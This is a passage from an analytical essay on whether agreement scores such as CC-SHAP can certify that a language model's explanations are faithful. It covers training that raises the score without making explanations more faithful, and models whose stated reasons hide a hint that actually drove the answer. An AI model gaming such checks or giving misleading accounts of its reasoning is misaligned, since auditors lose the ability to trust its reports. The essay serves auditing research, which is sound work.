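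They first trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and calculated each feature's Shapley value, which measures how much it contributed to the probe's prediction. Then they increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". If the attributions were accurate, features with large Shapley values should have had large effects, and the signs should have matched.

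For the size of the effect, the rank correlation was 0.26 with a linear probe and 0.28 with a small neural network probe. (A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The Shapley values thus accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the ranking. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero. The linear probe's plain weights, which need no Shapley calculation, had a correlation of 0.41 for direction.

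Those Shapley values were averages over 2,000 sentences. CC-SHAP scores one example at a time, so the results for single sentences are more relevant to it. For these, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off instead of turning them up, and the average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.10 for the network. These correlations are weak, though better than those for the averaged values. CC-SHAP keeps the signs of the attributions, so errors in direction affect its score. If two words are equally important, one wrong sign can reduce an agreement of 1 to 0.

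In another test with a known cause, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They checked whether the attributions identified the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deleted words mattered. They suggest that a deletion may spread its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect, and warn against concluding from such a result that no feature carries the effect.

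SHAP and two gradient-based methods also agreed much more with one another than any of them did with the measured effects. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe. Methods can therefore agree and still give an incorrect account of the model.

This is only indirect evidence about CC-SHAP. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed outputs to internal features rather than words, and they computed Shapley values for the probe but measured effects in GPT-2 itself. The probe's accuracy was about 76% at best, and it may have relied on features that GPT-2 uses for something else, so part of the mismatch could come from the probe. Sampling error did not contribute in the linear case, because the Shapley values there were exact.

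### Larger and newer models

Nobody knows whether CC-SHAP does better on the models that auditors most need to check. Zaman and Srivastava ran four of the other measures on 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but left out CC-SHAP because it was too slow, especially with facts added to the prompt. No later test of CC-SHAP against known truth appears to exist, on larger or newer models.

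The results for the other measures give little basis for a guess. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions, the rewording test improved from 0.74 to 0.94 on object counting and from 0.51 to 0.75 on fact checking, but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on the analogy task. The edits worked more reliably in the larger models, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate labels.

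## What happens when models are trained to agree

Nobody had trained the models in these tests to get a high agreement score. Training on a score can weaken its link to faithfulness, because training rewards whatever raises the score. A model could raise it by giving its real reasons, by choosing wording that happens to depend on the same prompt words as its answer, or by changing how it reaches its answers, and training favours whichever change is easiest to learn.

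Even picking the best of several explanations can invalidate a certificate. Suppose only 1% of a model's unfaithful explanations score above 0.8. If the developer samples five unfaithful explanations and shows the auditor the highest-scoring one, that explanation passes about 5% of the time, assuming the scores are independent. With a hundred samples, it passes 63% of the time. The model and the scoring method are the same, but the stated error rate no longer holds. Training on the highest-scoring samples builds this selection into the model.

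### Half a million explanations, two attribution methods

Admoni and colleagues tried such training on a large scale. They first built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank from 21,445 questions in four multiple-choice datasets. Two chat models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, answered each question and wrote five explanations per answer. Counting each combination of question, model and attribution method separately gives more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations. (Their introduction gives smaller totals, 23,000 and 116,000.)

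CC-SHAP takes four minutes per example, so scoring that many explanations would take one machine more than three years. They therefore used two faster attribution methods. LIME masks random parts of the prompt, here 500 times per output, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the remaining words. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) applies Integrated Gradients to the values in one of the model's layers. With both methods, they attributed the log-probability of the explanation as a whole, so words the model was almost certain to produce add little. CC-SHAP gives those words full weight.

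Agreement was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the average LIME scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011, and neither group scored consistently higher. An auditor therefore can't treat high agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. This isn't evidence against the score as a measure of faithfulness, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer.

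### Cosine or rank correlation

Admoni and colleagues compared attributions by cosine similarity, as CC-SHAP does, and by Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the tokens. If one numbers the *m* tokens from the lowest attribution to the highest in each list, and $d_j$ is the difference between token *j*'s two ranks, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The two measures can differ widely, as a made-up prompt with four tokens shows.

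| Answer's attribution | Explanation's attribution | Cosine | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.80, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| (0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28) | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the answer and the explanation both depend almost entirely on the first token, but the order of the three unimportant tokens lowers the rank correlation. In the second row, the explanation depends almost equally on all four tokens, but the rank correlation is still perfect. Real prompts contain many unimportant tokens, and a little sampling error can reorder them.

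Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation to cosine similarity because it varies more between explanations of the same answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.051 by rank correlation and the best averaged 0.318. By cosine similarity, the averages were 0.077 and 0.087. They take this as evidence that rank correlation better detects differences in quality. In one of their examples, a model answered "windy" to a question about sails. The explanation with the highest rank correlation (0.25) said that wind fills sails, while the one with the lowest (0.08) focused on calm seas.

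However, noise also produces a wide spread. For example, the lowest of five random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.17 and the highest 0.83. If an explanation's ranks were unrelated to the answer's, the rank correlation would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ for a prompt of $m$ tokens. At about 77 tokens, this variation alone would produce a gap between best and worst as large as the one on ECQA. A multiple-choice question with its instructions can easily be that long, so noise could account for much of the spread. Rerunning LIME with new random masks would show whether the same explanation still scores highest.

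### Training on the best and worst of five

For each training question, Admoni and colleagues took the explanations with the highest and lowest rank correlations. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows the LIME results for the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA questions held back from training.

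| | Untrained model | Untrained model answers, trained model explains | Trained model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, worst of five | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| Rank correlation, mean | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Rank correlation, best of five | 0.313 | 0.329 | 0.335 |
| Cosine, mean | 0.0805 | 0.0810 | 0.0972 |
| Answers correct | 70.3% | 70.3% | 69.7% |

The improvement in the mean is much larger than the reported margin of about 0.002, but it is small on a scale from −1 to 1. It carried over to two datasets that the models had not trained on, where the mean rank correlation rose by 10 to 14% when the trained model both answered and explained. But when the untrained 8-billion-parameter model gave the answers, the trained model's explanations scored 3 to 6% lower than the untrained model's own on one of these datasets.

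Repeating the training on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, had almost no effect. The worst-of-five rank correlation rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, while the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Admoni and colleagues describe this as the same trend on a smaller scale, but the fall in the median is about twenty times as large as the rise in the worst case.

When they fine-tuned the Llama model only to imitate the highest-scoring explanations, its mean rank correlation dropped from 0.182 to 0.107. They conclude that a model needs to see rejected explanations as well as preferred ones. But imitation can work with different examples. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning models on one-word explanations constructed to match their own predictions raised faithfulness scores in most settings. If the best of five explanations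 scored highest partly because of noise, imitating it would teach a model little about faithfulness.

### Gains that stay with one method

If training had made the explanations more faithful, one would hope to see gains under other attribution methods too. Admoni and colleagues found that the gains were largely limited to the method used in training. In eight comparisons, the mean rank correlation for models trained with LIG and scored with LIME changed by between −0.005 and +0.004. They report that gains also failed to carry over from LIME to LIG, or to KernelSHAP, but give no figures. The KernelSHAP figures would be especially useful because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values and, like LIME, fits a linear model to masked prompts. Different definitions of a contribution would not easily explain a failure to transfer between two such similar methods.

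Admoni and colleagues also compared how LIME and LIG ranked the same five explanations on 10,880 ECQA questions. The methods agreed about 20% of the time on the top explanation and about 60% on the top three. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings would give the same figures. Two random rankings of five items have the same top item one time in five. The top-three figure isn't defined, but both natural readings give 60% by chance. If it measures how often one method's top explanation is among the other's top three, the probability is 3/5. If it measures the overlap between the two top-three sets, random sets share 1.8 items on average, which is 60% of three.

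Since the published figures are rounded, the LIME and LIG rankings may agree slightly. But if they are close to unrelated, the explanation with the higher LIME score will also have the higher LIG score only about half the time, so training on preferences based on LIME gives no reason to expect better LIG scores. In that case, the two methods also can't both be good at identifying the most faithful explanation, because they would then often pick the same one.

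The methods even disagree about which model is more self-consistent. These are the untrained models' mean scores on ECQA:

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, rank correlation | 0.182 | 0.225 |
| LIME, cosine | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| LIG, rank correlation | 0.425 | 0.367 |
| LIG, cosine | 0.012 | 0.023 |

Each change of method or measure reverses the order of the models, and the same happens on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The models' accuracy also differs between the LIME and LIG tests, so the two tests probably did not use exactly the same questions. Even when models are compared on average, then, the result depends on choices that have no obvious right answer.

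Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which methods that people treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same baseline, the same way of altering inputs and the same definition of the output for a partial input. Otherwise they measure different things, and their results need not match. LIME and LIG don't meet this condition, so their disagreement doesn't show that either one is calculated incorrectly.

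Admoni and colleagues similarly conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions, and they advise choosing the attribution method that best fits the purpose. But an auditor wants to know whether the stated reason is the real one, and that goal gives no reason to choose LIME over LIG. Whether an explanation is faithful also doesn't depend on how someone later calculates attributions.

### Does the rise in cosine rule out an artefact?

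Admoni and colleagues deny that training merely exploited quirks of the attribution method. They selected explanations by rank correlation alone, but cosine similarity also rose, by up to 92.8%. They argue that "gaming method-specific noise would degrade unoptimized metrics, not improve them."

Gains on both cosine similarity and rank correlation don't rule out that training exploited a flaw in the attributions, because both measures use the same attributions. Suppose the attributions for three tokens are (3, 1, 2) for the answer and (1, 3, 2) for the explanation. The cosine is 0.71 and the rank correlation is −1. Then suppose training changes how the model reacts to masked prompts, so that LIME overestimates the third token by 4 in both attributions. They become (3, 1, 6) and (1, 3, 6), which raises the cosine to 0.91 and the rank correlation to 0.5, although the model uses the three tokens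 in the real prompt exactly as before. A second measure can reveal that training exploited a peculiarity of rank correlation, but detecting that it exploited a peculiarity of LIME requires a different way of calculating attributions. The gains disappeared when attributions were calculated differently.

The size of the increase is also misleading. The 92.8% is a rise from 0.011 to 0.021 in the smaller model's worst-of-five score. And for the larger model on ECQA, nearly all of the increase in LIME cosine depends on who gives the answer. It was 20.7% when the trained model answered and explained, but 0.6% when the trained model explained the untrained model's answers. Better explanations of the original decisions can't account for most of that increase. (With LIG, the larger model's cosine rose by 37% in both cases, though only from about 0.012 to 0.017.)

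The fine-tuning experiment gives another reason for doubt. When the fine-tuned model gave both the answers and the explanations, its mean cosine rose slightly, from 0.0805 to 0.0819, while its rank correlation, which Admoni and colleagues trust more, fell by 41%.

### Telling better explanations from better scores

The other checks don't test whether the explanations are faithful. Three annotators found the explanations about as plausible after training as before, and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions changed by less than one percentage point.

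One could test whether training for agreement makes explanations more faithful by training a model on ordinary questions and then planting hints in new ones. If it does, the model should acknowledge hints that changed its answer more often than before training, but not hints that made no difference. If acknowledgements rise equally in both cases, the model has only learned to mention hints.

In a second experiment, researchers could test the score on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, using the model before and after training. If the scores of both kinds rise equally, more unfaithful explanations will pass the same threshold. An easier check is to let the trained model write the explanations but calculate both attributions with the untrained model. Any remaining gain must come from the text. Training another copy on pairs chosen at random from the five explanations would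 show how much of the change is unrelated to the score.

*Drop the Act* (2026) used a fixed probe during training to filter out reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. Such reasoning fell by 11 to 100%, depending on the domain and model. The paper looks beyond the trained score to support this result, using independent judges, separate probe audits and control experiments.

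### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

Measures that change the reasoning and observe the answer can also make poor training targets. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation, write out its reasoning, and then decide whether to speak. One version received a reward only for correct decisions. Another received 30% more for a correct decision if cutting its reasoning short would have changed the decision. The bonus was meant to make the decision depend more on the reasoning.

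A decision can also change simply because the reasoning was disrupted. Without any reasoning, the untrained model speaks almost every time, so any disruption pushes it towards speaking. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Mendi and Bent therefore used the difference, 0.126, to measure how much the content of the first half matters. They trained each version three times and measured this difference again.

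| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Extra reward for dependence on reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

No trained model exceeded the untrained model's 0.126, and the results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. Mendi and Bent suggest that a model could earn the extra reward by depending on some reasoning being present, regardless of its content. An agreement score has a similar weakness, because masking the instruction in a prompt can disrupt both the answer and the explanation.

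This may not be why the reward failed. Training works by comparing the rewards for several attempts at the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when those rewards are identical. Under the original settings, this happened in about 15 in 16 groups of attempts. Training may therefore have had too little effect to show what would happen if the model learned to maximise the reward.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a clearer shortcut in models that process images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, they rewarded the models only when the answer was correct and matched the conclusion of the written reasoning. This kept reasoning and answers consistent. But when they also added correct and misleading captions to some training questions, the models learned to follow the helpful captions instead of working out which ones to trust. Zhao and colleagues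 stress that they measure whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal process.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) found in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that ordinary preference training can make a model's explanations less faithful, even though it doesn't target faithfulness. The reward model scores the explanation as well as the answer, so the model being trained can be rewarded for choosing whichever answer scores well and giving an acceptable reason for it. When they also gave the reward model a causal attribution of the answer, so that it could detect a mismatch with the explanation, the trained model gave fewer misleading explanations in controlled settings.

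### Rewarding the right mentions

The most promising results come from a reward that depends on what the explanation mentions. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if the insertion had changed its answer, and for leaving it out if not. They balanced the two cases so that always mentioning the insertion would earn no more reward than never mentioning it.

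After training on random words, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For hints, they report 0.66 and 0.61, up from near zero. (They give the same two figures for a different experiment on hints, in which models only predicted whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.)

This reward is much more closely connected to faithfulness than agreement between attributions is, but what the models learned was still narrow. Llama trained on random words reached only 0.18 on hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither did models trained on hints and tested on random words. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they give a reader less to check.

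Cheah and colleagues also tested each insertion's influence only once, before training. An insertion that flipped the model's answer then may stop doing so during training, but the reward still encourages the model to report an influence the insertion no longer has. They acknowledge that part of the measured gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the original test results. Retesting the insertions throughout training would remove the problem but require many more model runs.

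## What a passing score guarantees to an auditor

Suppose a developer gives an auditor an explanation with an agreement score of 0.9. Even if nobody trained the model on the score, the auditor has to decide how strongly 0.9 indicates that the explanation is faithful. A guarantee could come from a mathematical proof about attributions, or from measuring how often unfaithful explanations pass. So far, the proofs mostly concern what attributions cannot show.

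### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions reveal how a model responds when an input changes, for example whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's score. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, another name for efficiency: the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline.
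- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so do Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

The problem appears even in a model whose only input is income. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and the baseline is $60,000. By completeness, the attribution for income must equal the model's score at $40,000 minus its score at $60,000.

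| | Score at $38,000 | Score at $40,000 | Score at $42,000 | Score at $60,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 |

Earning $2,000 more helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, but income gets an attribution of 0 in both. Lowering both models' scores at $60,000 to 0.20 would change both attributions to 0.30 without changing any scores near $40,000.

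The proof does this for any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. It requires the baseline to sometimes fall outside the narrow range of values in question, as $60,000 does here. It also requires the possible models to include functions that behave in the specified way inside that range and consist of straight segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this. The proof fixes the behaviour inside the range, then adjusts a slope outside it until the average output over the baseline gives the desired attribution. With several inputs, linearity lets the proof adjust the function for each input separately.

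This gives two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviours, so a test that uses only attributions must accept both equally often. Let *a* be the lowest probability with which the test accepts a model that has the behaviour, and *b* the highest probability with which it accepts a model that lacks it. Then

$$a\le b$$

whatever the test does with the attributions. Flipping a coin without looking at the model already achieves *a* = *b*. In this worst-case sense, the test does no better than guessing.

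### From one attribution to two

Comparing two attributions doesn't avoid the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for models with several outputs, which applies here if the answer's probability and the probability of each explanation token are treated as outputs of one function. For any behaviour of these outputs near the actual input, and any set of attributions, some model has both. However the answer and explanation respond to small changes to the input, the cosine similarity between their attributions could therefore be 0.9 or −0.9. The agreement score is calculated from the attributions, so a test based on the score cannot use more information than a test that sees all of them.

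The extension needs two small repairs. The published proof sets all attributions to zero, where cosine similarity is undefined, but any other values work as well. The condition on the possible models also becomes more demanding, since it allows for up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> straight pieces with *n* inputs, or about a million for 20 words. The functions the proof constructs are much simpler, because each is a sum of one-input functions.

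Prompts consist of words, which don't have "nearby" values as incomes do, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for inputs with more than a few possible values. For CC-SHAP, a direct argument is easier. Its coalitions contain only the original tokens and the stand-in, so they don't constrain what the model does with any other prompt.

Suppose a model follows a professor's hint and explains, "I trusted the hint because it came from a professor. I would have ignored a student." Two models could give identical outputs for every coalition, and so get the same score, even though one ignores students' hints and the other follows them, which makes the explanation false for the second model.

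The coalitions include the prompt without the hint, so comparing it with the full prompt can show whether the hint mattered at all. But a Shapley value averages that comparison with many others, which is why the AND and OR rules for rejecting a loan had identical attributions.

### How often the worst case occurs

The theorem shows that some models defeat any such test, but not how common they are among models that people train. A score could fail for contrived models and still work well in practice. *XAudit* (2022), a study of how explanations can help auditors, found a similar gap between the worst case and practice. Its experiments needed far fewer queries on average than its worst-case estimates.

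Bilodeau and colleagues looked beyond the worst case in two ways. First, they considered one-input models of the form $ax^n-x$, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution did not match the actual direction of change at *x* = 1 in more than a quarter of these models. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a single feature's range, they used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

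These experiments probably make Shapley values look worse than they would in an audit of a planted hint. Removing a whole sentence is a large change, and a Shapley calculation includes that removal. But the experiments do show that the failures aren't limited to functions built for a proof.

An auditor who knows a model's prediction can rule out all models that would have predicted something else. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining models to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the set can fit random labels. SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer must add something to the explanation to make it more useful, such as evidence that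 the model is simple or that the explanation holds for a whole region of inputs. Their results are for tabular data, but large language models are also complex functions.

An auditor can also skip the attributions and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a smooth model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms.

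### When an irrelevant input ranks first

Even exact Shapley values can rank inputs misleadingly. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four binary inputs. The output is 1 if input 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise.

When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing input 2, 3 or 4 alone turns the output to 1, but changing input 1 alone has no effect. Marques-Silva and Huang call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. Here the only such set consists of inputs 2, 3 and 4, so input 1 is irrelevant. But when absent inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, input 1 has the largest Shapley value, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

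The value for input 1 is arithmetically correct, because setting input 1 to 0 does make an output of 1 more likely over all possible combinations. It is misleading only as an account of this particular case, which is what an explanation is supposed to give.

An agreement score can perversely rise when an explanation depends on an irrelevant input. An explanation that depends equally on the three relevant inputs, with attributions of (0, −1, −1, −1), has an agreement of 0.77 with the answer. If it also depends on the irrelevant input, with attributions of (1, −1, −1, −1), the agreement rises to 0.99. With a pass mark of 0.8, only the explanation that uses the irrelevant input would pass.

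Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 combinations of input values. This misranking was less common for single decisions, occurring in about 10% of all pairs of function and combination. An irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.2% of pairs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions exist for any number of inputs above two or three. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists further cases, including relevant inputs whose Shapley value is exactly zero, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves similar results. These results don't establish how often a trained language model behaves like these functions.

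*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the misrankings to the definition of *v*(*S*), the output for a partial input, rather than to Shapley's formula. It proposes a definition that avoids them, and argues that replacing absent inputs with baseline values, as CC-SHAP does, is also inadequate. An auditor therefore can't rely on the mathematical properties of Shapley values to guarantee that the score ranks the right words first.

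### From a score to a probability

Without a proof, the value of a pass depends on how often faithful and unfaithful explanations pass. In tests against known truth by Zaman and Srivastava, the diagnosticity of CC-SHAP for post-hoc explanations averaged about 0.55, so it scored the faithful explanation higher in 55% of pairs. Turning this into pass rates takes some assumptions. Suppose the scores of faithful and unfaithful explanations follow normal distributions with the same spread σ, and the two scores in a pair are independent. The distance between the averages is then

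$$d=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.55)\,\sigma\approx 0.18\,\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(0.55)\approx 0.126$ is the point below which 55% of a standard normal distribution lies. The two distributions overlap almost completely. A threshold halfway between the averages passes 53.5% of faithful explanations and 46.5% of unfaithful ones.

Suppose also that 10% of explanations are unfaithful before anyone computes a score. By Bayes' rule, the share of unfaithful explanations among those that pass is

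$$\frac{0.1\times 0.465}{0.1\times 0.465+0.9\times 0.535}\approx 0.088$$

A pass lowers the probability that the explanation is unfaithful from 10% to 8.8%, and a fail raises it to 11.4%.

A stricter threshold helps only modestly. If the auditor sets it so high that only 2.3% of unfaithful explanations pass, only 3.4% of faithful ones pass as well. Out of 1,000 explanations, about 33 would pass, and about two of these would be unfaithful. This lowers the probability that a passing explanation is unfaithful to 6.9%, but the auditor would reject nearly every explanation.

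The same calculation shows what a better score would achieve, again with 10% of explanations unfaithful beforehand.

| Diagnosticity | Halfway threshold: faithful that pass | Halfway threshold: unfaithful share of passes | Strict threshold: faithful that pass | Strict threshold: unfaithful share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 53.5% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.75 | 68.3% | 4.9% | 14.8% | 1.7% |
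| 0.90 | 81.8% | 2.4% | 42.6% | 0.6% |

To bring the unfaithful share of passing explanations down to 1% with the halfway threshold, a score would need a diagnosticity of about 0.975. Requiring an explanation to pass 17 independent checks, each as weak as CC-SHAP, would also work, but a faithful explanation would pass all 17 only about once in 40,000 attempts. Running the same score 17 times wouldn't count as independent checks.

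### How far to trust these figures

The figure of 0.55 comes from comparing pairs of explanations for the same question, whereas an auditor usually has one explanation and a fixed threshold. Scores within a pair are likely to be correlated, since the model, prompt and answer are the same. If that correlation is 0.9, a diagnosticity of 0.55 means that the average scores of faithful and unfaithful explanations differ by only 0.06σ. Passing a threshold halfway between those averages then lowers the probability that an explanation is unfaithful from 10% to 9.6%.

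The assumption of equal spread matters most for strict thresholds. Suppose the scores of unfaithful explanations vary 1.5 times as much as those of faithful ones, and the diagnosticity is still 0.55. If 2.3% of unfaithful explanations pass a threshold, only 0.3% of faithful ones do. Unfaithful explanations then make up 48% of those that pass, so a very high score would be a warning sign. Nobody has published the distributions needed to rule this out.

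The starting figure of 10% is also only an illustration. If half of the explanations are unfaithful, as may happen when a model has followed a misleading hint, 46.5% of those that pass the halfway threshold are still unfaithful, as are 40% of those that pass the strict threshold. The 0.55 comes from prepared explanations, not from ones the models wrote themselves.

### What a measured guarantee would take

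An auditor could avoid most of these assumptions by directly measuring how often unfaithful explanations pass. Suppose the auditor scores 300 explanations known to be unfaithful and none passes. If the true pass rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is below 5% when *p* is above 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such explanations pass. If one of the 300 passes, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a false pass.

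CC-SHAP would probably not meet this standard at a useful threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, about 140 of the 300 would pass at the halfway threshold, and about seven would pass even at the strict one.

The limit applies only to cases of the same kind as the 300. If they come from five types of hint, with 60 cases each, the limit for any one type is about 5%, and the test establishes no limit for a sixth type. The cases must also be independent. Ten explanations for each of 30 questions provide much less evidence than one explanation for each of 300 questions, because whatever makes a score misleading for one explanation probably affects all ten explanations of the same question. A new test is needed for a new version of the model or after training on the score.

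The threshold must be fixed before the test, because afterwards someone could set it just above the highest score in any 300 cases and report that none passed. The auditor also needs a set of faithful explanations, because a threshold that nothing passes would meet the 1% limit too. With a diagnosticity of 0.55, a threshold that 1% of unfaithful explanations pass lets through only 1.6% of faithful ones. If 10% of all explanations are unfaithful, about 6.6% of those that pass are unfaithful, so a pass would mean very little even though the certificate is valid.

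Finding 300 suitable cases is the hardest part. Planted hints can produce explanations that deny a known influence, but not explanations that are unfaithful for other reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Certified attributions

Some attribution methods come with a proven guarantee. One is Wang and Jia's EnsembleSHAP, which explains classifiers that decide by vote. Such a classifier predicts a label for each of many random subsets of a text's words and outputs the most common label. EnsembleSHAP gives each word an importance proportional to how often the subsets containing it produce that label.

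Suppose an attacker changes the winning label by changing at most *T* words. The attacker can affect only the votes of subsets that contain a changed word. Many of these subsets have to choose the new label for it to win, which tends to raise the importance of the changed words. Wang and Jia derive from this a minimum number of changed words that must appear among the *e* most important ones. They tested it on sentiment and news classifiers at 99% confidence, using 10,000 subsets per text that each kept a fifth of the words. The share of changed words guaranteed to appear among the most important rose when the method reported more words as important, and fell when the attacker could change more words.

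The proof is possible because it covers only classifiers in which each vote depends on a small part of the text. The method also gives up some of the properties that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires. It keeps the Shapley values' order of importance but not the values themselves.

This guarantee could help someone find words that an attacker changed to flip a label. It doesn't cover a misleading hint that was part of the original text, or any explanation the model writes. If an attacker added a professor's hint and it changed the vote, the guarantee might ensure that the hint's words appear near the top of the list, but the model could still write that it had ignored the professor. Certifying one attribution also doesn't certify that it is similar to another.

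### Access and settings

An auditor who wants to compute an agreement score needs more than the answer and the explanation:

- Token probabilities. The auditor must get the probability of a given answer and of every token in a given explanation for altered prompts.
- Enough model runs. Scoring 300 unfaithful and 300 faithful explanations once takes about 40 hours at four minutes each. With ten orders instead of one and four different stand-ins, it would take more than two months on one machine.
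- The full prompt. This includes instructions from the developer, earlier messages and any documents the model retrieved. If the decisive hint is in a part that the auditor can't alter, it gets no attribution and the score ignores it.
- The full reasoning. If the model wrote a chain of thought before answering, the auditor needs the original text. A summary has different tokens, and the model didn't use it to produce the answer.
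- The deployed model. Scores for a research version, or for a version compressed in a different way, may not apply to the one that people use.

Before seeing any scores, the auditor should also write down the stand-in, the units (tokens, phrases or facts), the number of orders, which part of the prompt counts, the similarity measure and the threshold. The auditor should specify which explanation to score, such as the first one the model produces, so that nobody can pick the best of several.

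Finished attributions supplied by the developer aren't enough for an auditor. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who receive only predictions and explanations for a sample of cases. The paper treats each explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the case, so checking the rule requires several cases from that region. With many input features, the regions are often so small that the auditor would need an enormous sample to tell a real explanation from an invented one. Shapley values don't fit this framework because they don't come with such a region, but an auditor who can't run the model to check them faces the same problem.

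Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data. Even then, they regard passing their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting whoever supplies the explanations. Developers can also build models that mislead attribution methods that work by altering inputs, so a good score from an untrusted developer is weaker evidence than the same score from a neutral party.

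### Sorting cases for review

A score that is too weak to certify an explanation can still help decide which explanations to review first. Mistakes matter less here, because a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 out of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful. A reviewer who picks 100 at random will find about 10 of them, while one who reviews the 100 with the lowest scores will find about 13. With a diagnosticity of 0.75, reviewing the 100 lowest scores would find about 32.

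At its measured accuracy, CC-SHAP is hardly worth using for this. Computing the scores takes nearly three days, and the reviewer could instead find three more unfaithful explanations by checking another 30 at random. Using CC-SHAP makes more sense if the scores already exist for another purpose, or if a test on the auditor's own cases shows that they work better there. The reviewer should still check some high-scoring explanations at random, since most of the unfaithful ones will be outside the lowest-scoring group.

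### Comparing versions under fixed settings

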